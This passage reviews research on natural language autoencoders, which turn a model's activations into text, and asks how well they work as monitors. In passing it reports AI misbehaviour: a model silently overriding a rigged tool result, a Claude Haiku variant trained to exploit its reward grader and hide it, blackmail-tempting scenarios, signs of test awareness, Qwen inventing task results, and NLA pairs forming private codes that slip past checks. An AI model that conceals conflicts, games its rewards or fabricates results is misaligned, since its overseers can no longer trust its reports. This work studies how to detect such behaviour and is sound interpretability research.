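An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it switched to Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

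In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of SAE features showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, which supports part of this account.

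The researchers also ran an auditing game in which an AI agent tried to identify the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They had trained this model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

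NLA descriptions also suggested that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than its written output shows. The descriptions contained signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. They took 50 from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, they would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

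The NLA produced both false positives and false negatives. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing tests, so a topic was mistaken for a state of mind, as also happens with features labeled "deception". In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read what the model had written. The sample of 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant sentence, but the model's stated suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to it. A description that contains nothing alarming therefore gives an operator little reassurance.

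To check whether the NLA tracked something real, the researchers made test prompts more realistic and steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested. The NLA's measure generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that this state need not be a belief. A state that responded to exam-style formatting would have passed the same checks.

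The compute NLAs require also limits their use as monitors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. Researchers can run NLAs on a few suspicious passages, but not on all of a model's work.

### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn prominently that NLAs invent details. For example, while the model was reading a couplet about a rabbit, a description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

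The researchers had a language model check the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about various texts. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text never mentions.

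Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be useful for checking any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes and to confirm anything important by other means. This is sensible advice for a researcher who is forming hypotheses, but it is harder for an operator to follow, because the claims that call for action are usually details. If the theme is that the agent is managing files, the operator may need to act on a detail such as "the agent is deleting the audit log", and claims of that kind were wrong about three times in four.

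An operator can at least check the second claim against the transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that the same problem could affect claims about a model's internal reasoning, which are harder to verify. An operator would most want an NLA for those claims.

### Why a false description can rebuild the right activation

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives an example of how little one false claim can affect the reconstruction. A verbalizer's description of a conversation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A second description was identical except that it replaced "trademark" with "copyright", which made one of the nine claims false.

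Each activation can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, so that the angle between two arrows measures how different they are. In Denamganaï's experiments, the reconstructor typically missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word of the description moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. A sideways move like this barely changes the size of the error, just as someone 22 km from a town who walks 1.6 km sideways ends up √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 km, away.

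The measured change, averaged over descriptions with one false claim, was also 0.06 degrees. Replacing the description with one of a different conversation added 23.86 degrees. Training minimizes the squared error, which for arrows of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle.

| Description | Angle from the true activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("trademark") | 22.00° | 0.146 |
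| One false claim ("copyright") | 22.06° | 0.146 |
| Description of another conversation | 45.86° | 0.607 |

The false claim raises the squared error by about half a percent, so training barely penalizes it. Describing the wrong conversation quadruples the error. A verbalizer trained this way will learn to identify which activation it has received, but may not learn to avoid false claims.

Zhang and Turner went much further and trained an NLA that got almost everything wrong. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they started one NLA from the usual summaries and another from summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false.

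| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims rated accurate before the final stage of training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims rated accurate after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. The accuracy of the NLA that started from the usual summaries fell by almost two-thirds during the stage that improved reconstruction.

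The few true statements may account for most of the FVE. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which concerns that word, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the rest of a description can apparently be false without lowering the FVE much.

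The result comes from one small model and a fifth of the usual training data, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the claims. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, so 7.6% is not a fair estimate for Anthropic's own audits. But that NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another reason not to treat a good reconstruction as evidence that the description is true.

### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï tested this concern. An operator who reads an NLA's description wants to know which of several possible accounts of the model is true. Denamganaï therefore treated the verbalizer's own description as the true account and checked whether a judge would rank it first among nine descriptions. The test used 40 real conversations and one publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

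Using human judges would have taken too long, so the reconstructor served as the judge. It converted each account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closest to the real one won. Denamganaï argues that this favors the NLA in two ways. The reconstructor had trained alongside the verbalizer, so it was already adapted to any habits of expression they shared, and it could compare each account with the real activation, which a human never sees. Denamganaï reasons that if even this judge fails, a person reading the account should not expect to do better.

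The judge favored the true account in all 320 comparisons when the other accounts described different conversations. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one claim changed, it favored the true account only 60.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the judge may have been doing no better than chance. Versions meant to change two or four claims gave similar results, but they still differed from the original by only one or two words.

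Given an altered account, the judge still picked the right conversation from 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original accounts. The reconstruction also depended little on the verbalizer's particular wording. When another model rephrased a description without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have for a different conversation.

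The judge may have weakly detected falsehood. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than random word swaps, but the judge did slightly better on the false claims. On six kinds of word swap, its results were within two percentage points of chance.

The claim that the test gives an upper limit for people is less secure than the result. The judge compared activations only by the angle between them, which may discard information. In a follow-up, a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from reworded or corrupted ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the angle. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the classifier on the false rivals. If it works there too, the descriptions contain more evidence about truth than the 60.2% suggests.

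The "true" accounts may also have been partly false. Denamganaï checked that the rivals' new content was absent from the conversation, but assumed that the verbalizer's original description was entirely true. Zhang and Turner's results for a closely related model make this doubtful. If "trademark" had also been invented, a perfect judge would have had no reason to prefer it to "copyright", and such cases would pull the score toward 50%.

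All the false claims concerned the content of the conversation, so a person with the transcript could probably have spotted many of them without an NLA. Denamganaï did not test a judge who had only the transcript. The test also didn't cover claims about what the model planned or intended. An NLA might do better or worse on those, depending on whether the activation records intentions more clearly than details of the text.

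### False wording that the reconstructor relies on

A false claim can also help the reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the character in a story is carrying a lamp. The reconstructor can learn that "mirror" stands for a lamp. Correcting the description would then make the reconstruction worse, so training would reward the pair for keeping the error.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes of this kind in small artificial worlds where every fact was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that the words had a private meaning, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. For the facts where codes had developed, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

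It is unclear whether full-sized NLAs develop such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, and Denamganaï's rephrasing test gives similar evidence. These tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording, but they might miss one like the lamp example, because "looking glass" is a good paraphrase of "mirror" and the reconstructor might treat the two the same way.

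Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because in a separate check a similar method detected a known topic in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be around 7%, and most claims would still have no support from the reconstruction score.

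Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study instead of the NLA. While that model trains, simple classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count against it. The model minimizes

(error in predicting text) + *w* × (error in reading the chosen facts)

where *w* sets the importance of keeping those facts readable. In the artificial worlds, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

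The improvement was smaller for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. About 44% of the words the NLA reported from the text actually appeared there, up from 6% without the extra training. A separate probe was more reliable. It scored a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without the training. Dingeto recommends using the NLA to generate claims and the probe to check them.

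The probe also worked when an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These substitutions removed most of the score's ability to penalize false claims, but the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95.2% of the time. The same kind of probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

But the method protects only facts that someone chose before training, and developers can't add it to a finished model. It therefore loses much of an NLA's main appeal, the ability to reveal something nobody expected. A fact can also be readable in the activations without affecting what the model does. A team that already knows which facts matter could train the probes and do without the paragraphs.

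### Rewarding accurate claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) kept the model, Qwen3-8B, fixed and changed how the NLA learns. They gave the verbalizer activations from many layers, plus a summary of activations from earlier tokens. They ended training with a short phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones.

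Applying this reward throughout training led the verbalizer to avoid errors by becoming vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is safer but less informative. Brief use of the reward made claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

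Claude both rewarded the claims during training and graded them afterwards, so part of the gain may come from the NLA learning what Claude accepts. The brief reward also made the NLA less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations. Checking claims against the text could cause this, because a report of something that is in the model's activations but not in the text looks like a mistake, even though such reports are the ones monitoring needs most.

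*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead trains a decoder to prefer better descriptions over worse ones. It reports that this preference training raised the decoder's performance from below that of existing methods to above that of the best one.

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one, they gave Qwen impossible clerical tasks and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", and the false alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. The results are encouraging evidence that an NLA can reveal a lie, but they varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare NLA versions.

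The improved NLA beat the standard one on most of the other tests. For example, it was better at revealing when a passage from a book was written. Qwen could often date a passage more accurately from an NLA's descriptions than from the passage itself. Given only the passage, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so a team may sometimes learn more by giving the text to a stronger model.

The improvements did not help determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changing a prompt would affect a model's behavior.

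More training did not reliably help either. Every test score rose during the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the NLAs kept getting better at rebuilding activations but got worse at revealing when a passage was written and how the model had solved a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because the verbalizer has limited space, it may drop information useful to auditors to fit in details that help the reconstructor. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction score could therefore give auditors a worse tool.

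### Whether people act on the descriptions

No published study appears to have measured how human readers act on an NLA's descriptions. An AI agent read them in Anthropic's auditing game, the reconstructor read them in Denamganaï's test, and Claude did most of the reading in Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations. Two of Fraser-Taliente's colleagues graded 186 descriptions by hand, but only to check that an automatic grader could recognize mentions of being tested.

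Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat a description as testimony, and the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. They point to Anthropic's announcement, which presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and to news coverage that repeated the idea. They did not measure how readers respond, but their prediction is plausible because fluent explanations have led people to abandon correct answers in experiments.

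Anthropic's researchers had time to investigate the descriptions and other tools to confirm what they found. An operator with two hundred transcripts to review would not have that time or those tools. An experiment could give such operators descriptions of a model trained to have a known hidden goal, change the stated goal in half of the descriptions, and count how many operators act on the false version.
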